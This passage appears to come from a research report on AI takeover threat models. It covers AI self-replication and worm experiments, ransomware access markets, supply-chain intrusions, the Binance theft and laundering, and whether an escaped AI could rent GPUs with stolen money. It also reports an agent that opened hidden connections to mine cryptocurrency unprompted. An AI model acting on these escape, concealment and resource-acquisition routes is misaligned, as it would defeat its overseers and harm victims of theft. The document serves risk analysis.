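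The number of machines an AI could break into would probably limit a large outbreak more than copying speed would. If every copy made one more each hour and none failed, a single copy would become 16.8 million in a day, more than the world's stock of AI chips measured in H100s. The copies would run out of machines they could break into long before then. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding GPU servers that an AI can reach and exploit, but they did not test this because they gave the agent the address of each target.

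The target applications had planted flaws and no defences, and each stored login details for the server it ran on. Few real applications do, so a real attacker would normally need more steps. Some of these differences from real conditions matter less than they did in May, because later models have solved much harder simulated networks. But none of those tests required a model to find suitable GPU servers on the open internet either.

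The researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the results show the models' ability to do so, not their inclination. Air and colleagues cite AISI, which found that models' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in those tests.

### A worm with a few machines that think

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, found a way to use weak devices without dividing a model among them. They designed their self-spreading program, or worm, to install an open-weight model on every computer with a GPU that it took over. Copies of the worm on other machines, such as office computers and small connected devices, sent questions to one of the GPU machines and acted on the model's answers.

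Sending questions to a GPU server avoids most of the delay in the chain of 61 devices. A hijacked camera that does this waits for one network exchange per answer, instead of 61 hand-offs per word fragment. Botnet devices could provide footholds in many places while a much smaller number of servers ran the model.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a flaw worked, but other copies kept trying the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm could also use public descriptions of flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, taking full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

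In those 15 trials, though, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs instead of stolen ones, because Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs for several simulated networks. They tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a newly hijacked GPU machine, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge that the shared pool may have let the worm spread faster than it would have from one GPU machine, which could have become overloaded. Together, the two results make it plausible that such a worm could sustain itself on stolen GPUs, but no trial showed it doing so for a week.

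The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had antivirus or intrusion detection software, and each could reach all the others. Real companies often divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine cannot reach the rest. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, a far higher share than an ordinary office would have. The researchers had also written tools to help the worm copy itself, because the model made too many mistakes without them.

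Even with those advantages, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. WannaCry, a worm that used a fixed exploit, reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. But the AI worm can look for another way in when one flaw has been fixed. Its slow pace gives defenders more time, although faster models would reduce that time. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so its chances against an alert security team are unknown.

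### Training a stronger model

Training a stronger model on scattered machines is much harder than running more copies of an existing one.

During training, groups of machines usually work on different data and then combine what they have learned by exchanging updates about as large as the model. Epoch AI calculates that, using the simplest method, home computers with 60-megabit uploads would take about eight days to complete each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters. A full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

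Developers have found several ways to reduce the traffic between machines. Each machine can take up to 500 training steps before it exchanges anything. It can also round off its updates or send only the largest changes. If the model is too big for one machine, several machines can split it. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have used methods like these to train models with billions of parameters over the internet.

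The longer machines work separately, the less efficient training becomes, because what they learn is harder to combine. In published experiments, going from one group of machines to eight had the same effect as cutting the compute by a third. If that pattern continued, training on 10,000 groups would take about six times as much compute as training in one place.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At the end of 2025, these runs still used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training on that scale is technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will assemble enough machines this decade.

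Past projects suggest how large such a network could get. If all of Folding@home's peak computing power could be used for training for 100 days, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly as many as it took to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment was worth about $30 billion, and that much AI hardware would have been enough to train a leading model in 2025. But people joined both networks willingly, to help science or to earn money. A thief would have to keep control of enough machines for months while their owners tried to get them back.

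*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a related problem, in which a developer hides a large training run from regulators by spreading the hardware over many small sites. Each site has an ordinary 100-megabit connection and at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and the run can last up to two years. Matching the computing used to train GPT-4 would take 101 sites and about $91 million of hardware. Matching GPT-5, which used about three times as much computing, would take 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion of hardware.

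Memory is again part of the problem, because a small site cannot hold a very large model. The developer therefore has to train a model that is too small for the computing power used. In the GPT-4 case, Rahman estimates that the result would be only as good as a model trained in a normal data centre with 37% of the computing power.

Rahman's developer owns the hardware, whereas an AI that relied on theft would need to control more than 1,600 of the most expensive AI chips at 101 sites for up to two years, just to match the computing used to train a model from 2023. The attackers in Google's LLMjacking cases often lost access within hours or days. A more skilled attacker might keep access longer, but it would have to replace every site it lost and find enough spare capacity for a training run that uses the chips almost constantly.

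Improving an existing model is more realistic. Developers often have a trained model attempt many problems, then adjust its weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the work is running the model, which separate machines can do without exchanging much data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to the use of scattered machines. On present evidence, an AI that had stolen a few hundred GPU servers would probably gain more by running extra copies of itself on them than by trying to train a stronger successor.

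## Breaking into organisations: access brokers and ransomware

Organisations own most GPU servers and most of the accounts, secrets and control systems that a misaligned AI might want. Criminals already make a living by breaking into organisations. In a ransomware attack, they lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Halcyon (2026), which sells protection against such attacks, counted more than 8,000 reported or claimed cases in 2025, so there is plenty of evidence about how intruders get in and what they gain.

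### From a false alert to a ransom demand

In January 2025 an administrator at an IT provider, a company that runs other firms' computers, received an email that looked like a security alert about a new login to ScreenConnect, a program that lets providers control their customers' machines remotely. A link in the email led to a fake login page built to capture the administrator's details. Anyone who visited the site without using that link, such as a security researcher, landed on the real page. The security company Sophos attributed the attack to affiliates of Qilin, one of the most active ransomware groups.

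Affiliates are the criminals who carry out ransomware attacks. A group such as Qilin supplies the encryption program and publishes stolen data, and affiliates usually keep 70% to 80% of each ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). An affiliate can break into an organisation or pay an access broker, a criminal who breaks in and sells the access.

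Many intruders log in with a stolen or guessed password. Others exploit a flaw in equipment that can be reached from the internet. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a group that has exploited more than 16 vulnerabilities since 2023 in products such as email servers and remote-access equipment, often soon after the vulnerabilities were disclosed. Some criminals try bribery. Coveware by Veeam, which helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) that a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and later 25%, for access through his work computer.

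Most ransomware attacks seem to start without a software flaw. In a survey of victims, Sophos (2026) found that malicious email and phishing accounted for 50% of attacks, stolen login details for 23%, and exploited vulnerabilities for 18%, down from 32% a year earlier. Technical weaknesses played a larger role in the cases that the consultancy S-RM handled in 2025. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026) reports that 27.6% of ransomware intruders in those cases came in through flaws in internet-facing systems, and 34% through remote-access systems that required only one proof of identity, such as a password. The two groups of victims differ, but in both, most intruders could still have got in if every software flaw had been fixed.

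A single employee's login rarely gives access to the whole network, so the intruder maps it, looks for administrators' accounts and moves towards the servers that hold files and backups. Coveware saw this movement from machine to machine in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains that intruders mostly use the same remote-control and file-transfer tools as the victim's IT staff, which makes them hard to spot.

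Intruders copied data out of the network in 76% of cases. They encrypted data or disrupted services in only 42%, down from 58% in the previous quarter. Encryption uses a lot of processing power and can set off alarms, and a victim with good backups can restore the data without paying.

In 2024, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to a second, according to CrowdStrike. Gaining control of the whole network can take much longer. It took three to four days in the CyberStrikeAI attacks on schools and universities. AI agents may be shortening attacks. India's cybersecurity response team said that agents cut the time between entry and final impact from days to a few hours in a campaign against Indian financial firms (quoted in The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

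By comparison, Air and colleagues put the median time to detect an intruder at 10 days. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand money, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden might go undetected for longer.

The gang presses for payment by threatening to publish what it has stolen, and it may send samples to the victim's clients. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment was $1.88 million and the median was $150,000. A few law firms raised the average by paying very large sums to a group called Silent Ransom. Its members phoned employees while posing as IT support, and some walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. In the third quarter, the average fell to just over $1 million and the median rose to $400,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

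### What a way in costs

The average price of access to an organisation fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. These figures are from the security firm Darkweb IQ, cited in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI tools and the huge collections of passwords that malware gathers from infected computers. Much of what brokers sell is of limited use, and access that gives control of a large company's whole network still costs far more.

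Darkweb IQ's monthly counts for 2025 add up to about 8,900 private offers of access. SANS, which trains security staff, puts the average asking price that year at about $671, so all 8,900 would have cost about $6 million. A buyer would have found duplicates, logins that no longer worked and organisations with nothing worth taking. But an AI with a few million dollars could probably still buy access to thousands of organisations without finding any software flaws itself.

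Access brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, while ransomware gangs received about 58 times as much. This ratio overstates the profit on bought access, because many gangs break in without a broker and some use several methods. Microsoft's *Storm-0501 ransomware attacks expanding to hybrid cloud environments* (2024) describes a group that had worked with two brokers but also exploited known flaws in unpatched servers.

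Some gangs have more access than they can use. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the group The Gentlemen held about 14,700 devices it had already exploited, plus 969 working passwords for the remote-access function of a common firewall. The group carried out 383 known attacks in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if each attack used up one device, the devices would last more than nine years.

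Many of those devices may belong to organisations too small to be worth extorting. But the number of devices suggests that gangs have too few people to explore networks and bargain with victims, much as attackers seem to lack the time to exploit most disclosed flaws. AI agents could do the exploring and bargaining.

### More attacks, less money

Chainalysis adds up the ransom payments it can trace and revises each year's total as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* gives Chainalysis's early figures for 2021 and 2022. *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025) gives a later figure for 2023, the record year. Coveware measures the share of its own cases that end in payment.

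| Year | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Share of Coveware cases that ended in payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | 49% |
| 2022 | $567 million | 41% |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 37% |
| 2024 | $892 million | 30% |
| 2025 | $820 million (first count) | 24% |
| 2026, second quarter | not yet published | 19% |

Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million eventually. The gangs' total income is

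R = V × s × m

where V is the number of victims, s is the share who pay and m is the average payment. The number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the traced total fell by 8%. Income per claimed victim, s × m, therefore fell by 39%, or by about a third if the total reaches $900 million.

Other sources disagree about how many victims pay. The insurer Coalition (2026) reports that 86% of its customers refused to pay in 2025, and credits backups and planning. Sophos found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid. In S-RM's cases, the share who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, the opposite of Coveware's trend. Each source covers a different group of victims, and Coveware says its cases are not a representative sample. The evidence that payment rates fell is strong over five years but much weaker from one year to the next.

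Backups explain part of the fall, since a victim who can restore the data doesn't need to buy it back. They don't help against a threat to publish, and 30% of the S-RM victims whose backups fully worked still paid. But victims have learned that they can't rely on a gang's promise to delete stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. A South African software company, MIP Holdings, paid The Gentlemen in 2026, and the gang later tried to extort MIP's clients, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). Just 15% of Coveware's clients paid when gangs had stolen data without encrypting it.

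Police operations against LockBit and other large gangs have scattered affiliates among many smaller groups. Help Net Security reports that 117 groups claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second, and that the ten largest accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Some of the smaller groups use poor software. One program, VolkLocker, had a flaw that let some victims recover their data for free.

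Cheap access and quick data theft let gangs make up for lower income per victim by attacking more organisations. The number of attacks is uncertain, though, because it comes mainly from the gangs' own websites. Gangs claimed 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them. Some gangs repost old cases or copy other gangs' claims.

In February, Coveware's *Why zero-day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) suggested that gangs might go back to encryption or find other ways to profit from access, but encryption became less common over the next few months. The trend is still bad for an attacker who wants cash, because it has become easier to get into organisations but harder to make them pay. It is less relevant to an attacker who wants to cause damage. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5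 billion in economic damage, about three times all the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced that year.

### One supplier, many customers

An attacker can also reach many organisations at once by breaking into a company they all rely on. ConnectWise sells software to IT providers, and more than 100,000 of them use its platform. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) explains that the company's Cloud Backup product copies emails and files from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office service, so that customers can restore them after an accident or an attack. An administrator at each customer gives the program permission to read and write data without anyone signing in. ConnectWise's own login credential then works for every customer that has given this permission.

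In October 2026 attackers obtained that credential. ConnectWise has not explained how. Just before this, the same attackers had tried the usual method of guessing passwords, targeting 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that they used the stolen ConnectWise credential to try to log in to more than 2,250 customer environments. Each environment is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft 365, with its users, emails and files.

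The total number of successful logins is unknown. The security company Huntress found login attempts from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 environments, and the attackers had got into more than 300 of those environments. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-aligned group that used the AI hacking framework ARTEX. Singh (2026) reports in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, and quotes Microsoft's caution that a successful login does not prove that the attackers took any data.

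At one customer, a hijacked ConnectWise program made itself an administrator of the whole environment. Within about five minutes, it had added new credentials to two other trusted programs, one of them Huntress's own security software. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that these new credentials would have let the attackers return even after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen one. They were valid until 2028, but Huntress found and removed them.

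The main round of logins took two hours and 21 minutes on the morning of 15 October. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity that day but did not discover the misuse of its credentials until 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). It then shut down the service, which was fully back on 28 October, according to Kovar (2026) in *ConnectWise CTO*. This timing supports the fourth premise, that attackers can gain something lasting before anyone responds, but the attack's reach was limited. The attackers tried 16 organisations in fields such as national security and trade, and failed because most of them didn't use ConnectWise.

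A campaign from June 2026 shows the advantage of a supplier's credential over guessing passwords. Attackers made more than 81 million guesses at the passwords of Microsoft accounts. They got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Azure CLI Password Spray Hits at Least 78 Microsoft Accounts* (2026), or about one account per million attempts. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* reports that the attacks stopped when the company hosting the attackers' servers cut them off.

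Access to many organisations does not always bring in much money. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in a website-testing service, Optimizely, to put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. The code could steal card details and redirect cryptocurrency payments. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reports that researchers had traced only about $7,040 to the attacker by 16 November, though nobody knows how many cards the code exposed. In 2021 the gang REvil tried to make money more directly, by using Kaseya software to send ransomware through IT providers. *Minimizing the REvil Impact Delivered via Kaseya Servers* (Heinemeyer, 2021) says the providers it reached served more than 1,500 companies.

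The most damaging supplier attack spread well beyond its apparent target. In June 2017 the GRU hid malicious code, known as NotPetya, in updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no way to recover their data, even if they paid. It spread through each network without further instructions, using a leaked NSA exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also collected passwords from the computers it infected, so it could still spread to a fully patched computer if it had found an administrator's password elsewhere on the network.

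NotPetya spread from the Ukrainian offices of international companies to their networks in other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that the GRU had little control over where it went. An AI that released such a program could destroy machines it wanted to use, or alert people it wanted to avoid.

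### Access that nobody sells

A ransomware gang gives up its access when it sends the demand, because the victim then starts looking for the intruder. An AI might gain more by staying hidden. One login can lead to others, as Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes, and some of those logins might control cloud accounts with GPUs. An AI could also read a security team's emails to learn whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, or use a law firm's confidential files for blackmail.

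An attacker with access can also control decisions that people think they are making. In the Indian attacks, the intruders altered business records and approval arrangements, and the companies' ordinary payment systems then sent the money. No alarm went off because each payment followed the approved procedure. An AI could use the same method to order hardware or increase its computing allowance, though someone who compared the records with the original requests might catch it.

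An AI may gain more from passing as a legitimate program than from any single secret. The ConnectWise attackers impersonated a backup program, which could be expected to read thousands of files at odd hours. They were detected because the logins came from a commercial hosting company's address instead of Microsoft's cloud, where the program normally ran. A more careful attacker could have rented a server in Microsoft's cloud.

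### The people a ransomware gang needs

A gang has to trust its affiliates, trade with strangers and convince victims it will keep its promises. The founder of The Gentlemen seems to have been a leading Qilin affiliate who fell out with the group over an unpaid share. He took the dispute to a criminal forum, lost, and set up a rival group that lets affiliates keep 90% of each ransom. In September 2026 the ShinyHunters gang reportedly broke into the website of another gang, Cl0p, and claimed to have taken its source code and internal records. Such quarrels give investigators names, messages and sometimes whole databases.

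The payments can also be traced. Chainalysis can tell some gangs apart by how they launder their ransoms, and it found that ransom payments tend to rise in the 30 days after access brokers receive unusually large sums. Police can use such records to find the people involved. Spanish and German police arrested three people when they broke up the KillSec gang in 2026, including a suspected operator aged 16.

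AI agents could take over some of this work. Gangs were experimenting with AI negotiators by mid-2025, and in July 2026 researchers identified JadePuffer, which they believe was the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI. An AI that ran a gang by itself would have no affiliates who could quarrel with it or betray it, but it would still need victims to believe its promises and someone to accept its cryptocurrency.

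Those constraints matter much less if the AI wants the access itself. It could break in with a stolen password, take over an account and never contact the victim, leaving no negotiation or ransom payment to trace. Investigators would depend mainly on evidence from the victims' systems and the companies that hosted the attacker's servers.

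## Stealing money and turning it into compute

An intruder who takes over an organisation's accounts can use only what that organisation has. Money is more flexible, because an AI could spend it on processors and run them as an ordinary customer. For this part of the third premise to hold, the AI has to steal enough money and then find a seller of compute who will accept it.

The largest thefts hit cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that hold and trade digital coins for their customers. In October 2026, thieves stole more from one exchange, Binance, than Chainalysis traced in ransom payments from 2021 to 2025.

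### Twenty minutes at Binance

In June 2026 an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its coins, was trying to install an AI coding tool. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. According to a summary of Binance's incident report by the news site The Block, the company's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

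In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. He met the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company online, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). He then downloaded a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' machines, one of which had permission to start new programs on Binance's systems. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to start a program that ordered withdrawals from the wallets. Khaleej Times' *Binance hack* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because the signing system approved their orders.

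The theft lasted roughly 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*. Binance puts its loss at about $6.3 billion, or more than $5 million a second, though other estimates go up to $6.7 billion. The FBI blames the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*. North Korea denies involvement, and Kim Jong Un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

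The case supports the fourth premise. The attackers controlled an employee's computer for at least four weeks before the theft, and once the withdrawals began, most of the money was gone before anyone could have convened a meeting. The case is weaker evidence about software flaws. The attackers got in mainly by deceiving people and then used permissions that Binance had granted, so fixing every bug in Binance's code might not have stopped them. Binance also says it prevented 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so its defences usually worked.

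Some cryptocurrency is protected only by code, so a superhuman attacker might be able to steal it without months of preparation or a fake interview. In Anthropic's simulated thefts from smart contracts, Mythos Preview took $35 million without deceiving anyone.

### Money without a bank account

A bank has to know who its customers are, and it can refuse a payment or freeze an account. An AI has no passport and can't legally open an account in its own name, but it needs only a secret key to hold cryptocurrency, and any computer can generate one. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that no central authority processes cryptocurrency payments and nobody can normally reverse them. The ledger identifies the payer and the recipient only by their addresses, which are strings of characters.

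AI agents already use cryptocurrency with their owners' permission. One called Terminal of Truths promoted a coin it held until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Another, AIxbt, lost $100,000 when an attacker tricked it into sending the money, so an AI with a fortune might also have to defend it from thieves. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. That agent was turning computing power into money, the reverse of what a misaligned AI would do with stolen coins.

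Stolen cryptocurrency is easiest to stop where it passes through a company. Exchanges can check customers' identities and block suspicious deposits. The issuers of stablecoins, whose value usually follows the dollar, can freeze coins at a particular address. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* identifies three stages at which defenders can freeze stolen coins: when the thief converts them to bitcoin, converts them to a stablecoin, and cashes out at an exchange. Defenders have very little time to act at each stage.

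Exchanges in some countries barely check identities, and large ones also miss criminals. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that an address the US Treasury links to a launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel had received more than $700,000, nearly all of it from accounts at Coinbase, a US exchange.

### How much Binance and Bybit got back

Investigators froze some of the funds from the Binance theft within minutes, according to a Secret Service official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Within two days, the stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle had frozen more than $2.4 billion. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted, or 45% of what it had lost.

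The government usually asks a judge to order the forfeiture of frozen coins, and the judge decides who has a legitimate claim, so Binance does not automatically get them back. The Justice Department began such a case for more than $1.1 billion on 23 November. Whether the coins are frozen or returned makes little difference to a thief who wants to spend them.

Bybit, another exchange, lost almost $1.5 billion in February 2025 in a theft that the FBI also attributed to TraderTraitor. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that just under 4% of the money had been frozen. The type of coin probably explains much of the difference. The Bybit thieves took almost entirely ether and closely related coins, while a large part of the Binance haul was in stablecoins. Ether and bitcoin, unlike stablecoins, have no issuer who can freeze them. Most of what the Binance thieves still held a week later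 was ether and bitcoin.

The 45% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much defenders could freeze in future. An attacker who could choose what to steal would take bitcoin and ether first, and might lose little more than the Bybit thieves did.

### Brokers, borrowed identities and months of waiting

Launderers hide where stolen coins came from, which they can start doing immediately, then exchange the coins for money the thief can spend. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reports that within eight days the launderers had used more than 20,000 wallets and 65,000 transactions. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the laundering was clearly automated but saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions. It also estimated that the thieves had turned only a "negligible amount" into cash.

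Four weeks after the theft, researchers thought the launderers were getting closer to cashing out, according to Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*. More than $600 million had gone through THORChain, an exchange service run jointly by a network of about 100 computers, though some coins may have been counted more than once. The FBI had publicly asked the network to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain says it does not censor transactions or check identities. One of its founders replied to criticism, "It’s not laundering if you can track where it went!!!" Investigators can follow many of the coins on public ledgers, but that alone does not let them stop a transfer.

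Exchanging one coin for another is also cheap. The tracing company TRM Labs estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance money, less than 0.2% of the $600 million. Turning coins into cash costs more. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that middlemen sometimes buy stolen coins from North Korea at a discount, but does not give the size of the discount.

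This step also takes many people. Brokers and traders, often Chinese nationals, worked around the clock to move the Bybit money. Launderers use exchange accounts in the names of people who have sold or lent their identities, many of them from the Philippines, Indonesia or China. Investigators told Owen and També that these people usually want to stop once they learn they are acting for North Korea. When one exchange delays a suspicious transfer, the account holder may send it 50 to 70 complaints, some of them abusive.

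An exchange employee described North Koreans selling about $7,000 of cryptocurrency at a time. Selling $100 million that way would take about 14,000 sales. Larger deals go through brokers, and DL News mentions a partner in Hong Kong who helped convert more than $100 million from the Bybit theft.

ZeroShadow found that North Korea had laundered $1 billion of the Bybit money in about four months. An international team that monitors sanctions said that North Korea had converted all the Bybit money to cash by September 2025. That cannot be exactly right if some of the coins were still frozen, but both accounts suggest that most of the money was laundered within seven months. The Binance money may take longer to launder. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects months or even years, and says North Korea would profit hugely from even a fraction of it.

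North Korean hackers have a state's help. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* describes a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank who worked with brokers in China and Hong Kong to turn stolen cryptocurrency into dollars, then bought goods through front companies. An AI would have to hire such brokers without meeting them. Brokers who already serve anonymous criminals might not care who the client was, but they might also keep the money, since a client with no legal identity could not sue them.

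An AI might avoid some of this by not converting its cryptocurrency to cash. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoin users need exchanges less as more businesses accept the coins. If a seller of computing power accepted stablecoins, the AI could skip the conversion, which is the last and slowest step, although the coins' issuer could still freeze them.

### What the money would rent

Suppose an AI steals a sum S, defenders freeze a share f of it, and launderers keep a share d of the rest. If renting one GPU costs p per hour, the number of GPUs the AI can rent for a year of 8,760 hours is

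G = S × (1 − f) × (1 − d) / (8,760 × p)

Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for A100s. H100s cost more, and $2 to $3 an hour is a reasonable working figure, although prices move with demand and a buyer without identity documents might pay extra. At that price, $100 million buys 33 to 50 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 3,800 to 5,700 H100s for a year. If defenders froze 45% of the stolen money and launderers kept 20% of the rest, the AI would have to steal about $227 million to have $100 million to spend. Both percentages are guesses.

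| Money available to spend | H100s for a year at $3 an hour | H100s for a year at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3,800 | 5,700 |
| $1.5 billion (all the Bybit money) | 57,000 | 86,000 |
| $3.45 billion (the Binance money not frozen by 3 November) | 131,000 | 197,000 |
| $6.3 billion (all the Binance money) | 240,000 | 360,000 |

AI companies spend far more than $100 million on compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on it in 2024, so $100 million would have lasted about five days, and leading companies have spent far more since. All the money taken from Binance would rent 300,000 H100s, about as many as the largest data centres hold, for 10 to 14 months, but only if a provider had that many available and would accept the money.

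A smaller sum would still buy a lot of work. In an online debate about AIs that escape their developers' control, one participant roughly estimated that a very large model running on 160 H100s could write about 15,000 word fragments per second. If each task needs 50 fragments per second, those GPUs could handle 300 tasks at once. At that rate, $100 million would rent enough H100s (3,800 to 5,700) to handle about 7,000 to 10,000 tasks at once for a year. That would be a large organisation by human standards, but tiny compared with the AI companies that would be helping to look for it.

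Even slow laundering can pay for a lot of compute. The Bybit launderers processed a billion dollars in four months, or about $8 million a day. Renting an H100 costs $48 to $72 a day, so the money would have rented more than 100,000 H100s for those four months, before subtracting the launderers' share.

The AI could also steal money gradually, rather than in one enormous theft that brings in the FBI within minutes. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers took about $400 million over 18 months in a separate scheme called FaceStealer, which used fake video calls. That is about $22 million a month, enough to rent 10,000 to 15,000 H100s continuously. The US government disrupted the scheme only after those 18 months.

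### Whether anyone would sell

People who study AI risk disagree about whether sellers of computing power could shut out an AI with stolen money. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AIs able to copy themselves and survive on their own were a neglected danger, and called for a treaty to stop their spread. One critic replied that such AIs would live on the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. Another accepted that their crimes would be hard to stop but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. On this view, an AI becomes easier to detect as it runs more copies of itself.

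Others thought this underestimated how loosely people sell GPUs. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. Huge numbers of GPUs are already in private hands, including gaming cards that can run smaller models. An AI could pay people to buy hardware in shops or to set up companies that look like AI start-ups. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs lax to attract business.

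Stricter checks would make this harder, but checking a customer's name does little to stop a front company with a real director. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the rule would not bind sellers elsewhere. Smugglers have also bought restricted chips in large quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

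A cloud company that discovered an AI among its customers would still have to act. The forum post *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether staff at Amazon's cloud service would take a report of an escaped AI seriously, and whether they would have the legal right to switch off the servers. Cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend customers who break the law, so establishing that right is probably easier than convincing the provider that a customer who pays on time and seems to run a software business is a front for an AI.

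The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The person who argued most firmly that such AIs would be hard to eliminate did not think they could get 5% of the world's GPUs, and expected them to be shut out of most of the supply. Even if checks kept illicit buyers away from 99.9% of the world's AI chips, the remaining 0.1% would equal about 15,700 H100s, roughly three to four times as many as $100 million would rent for a year. Checks could therefore keep a rogue AI far smaller than a leading AI company and still leave it with thousands of GPUs.

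Scarcity may limit a large buyer more than identity checks do. Only a few companies can supply 100,000 GPUs at once, and they usually sell them through long contracts to customers they know well. An AI could spread its orders over many small sellers, but it would then have to manage more accounts, and more people might become suspicious. Stolen cloud accounts avoid the seller's checks but often last only hours or days.

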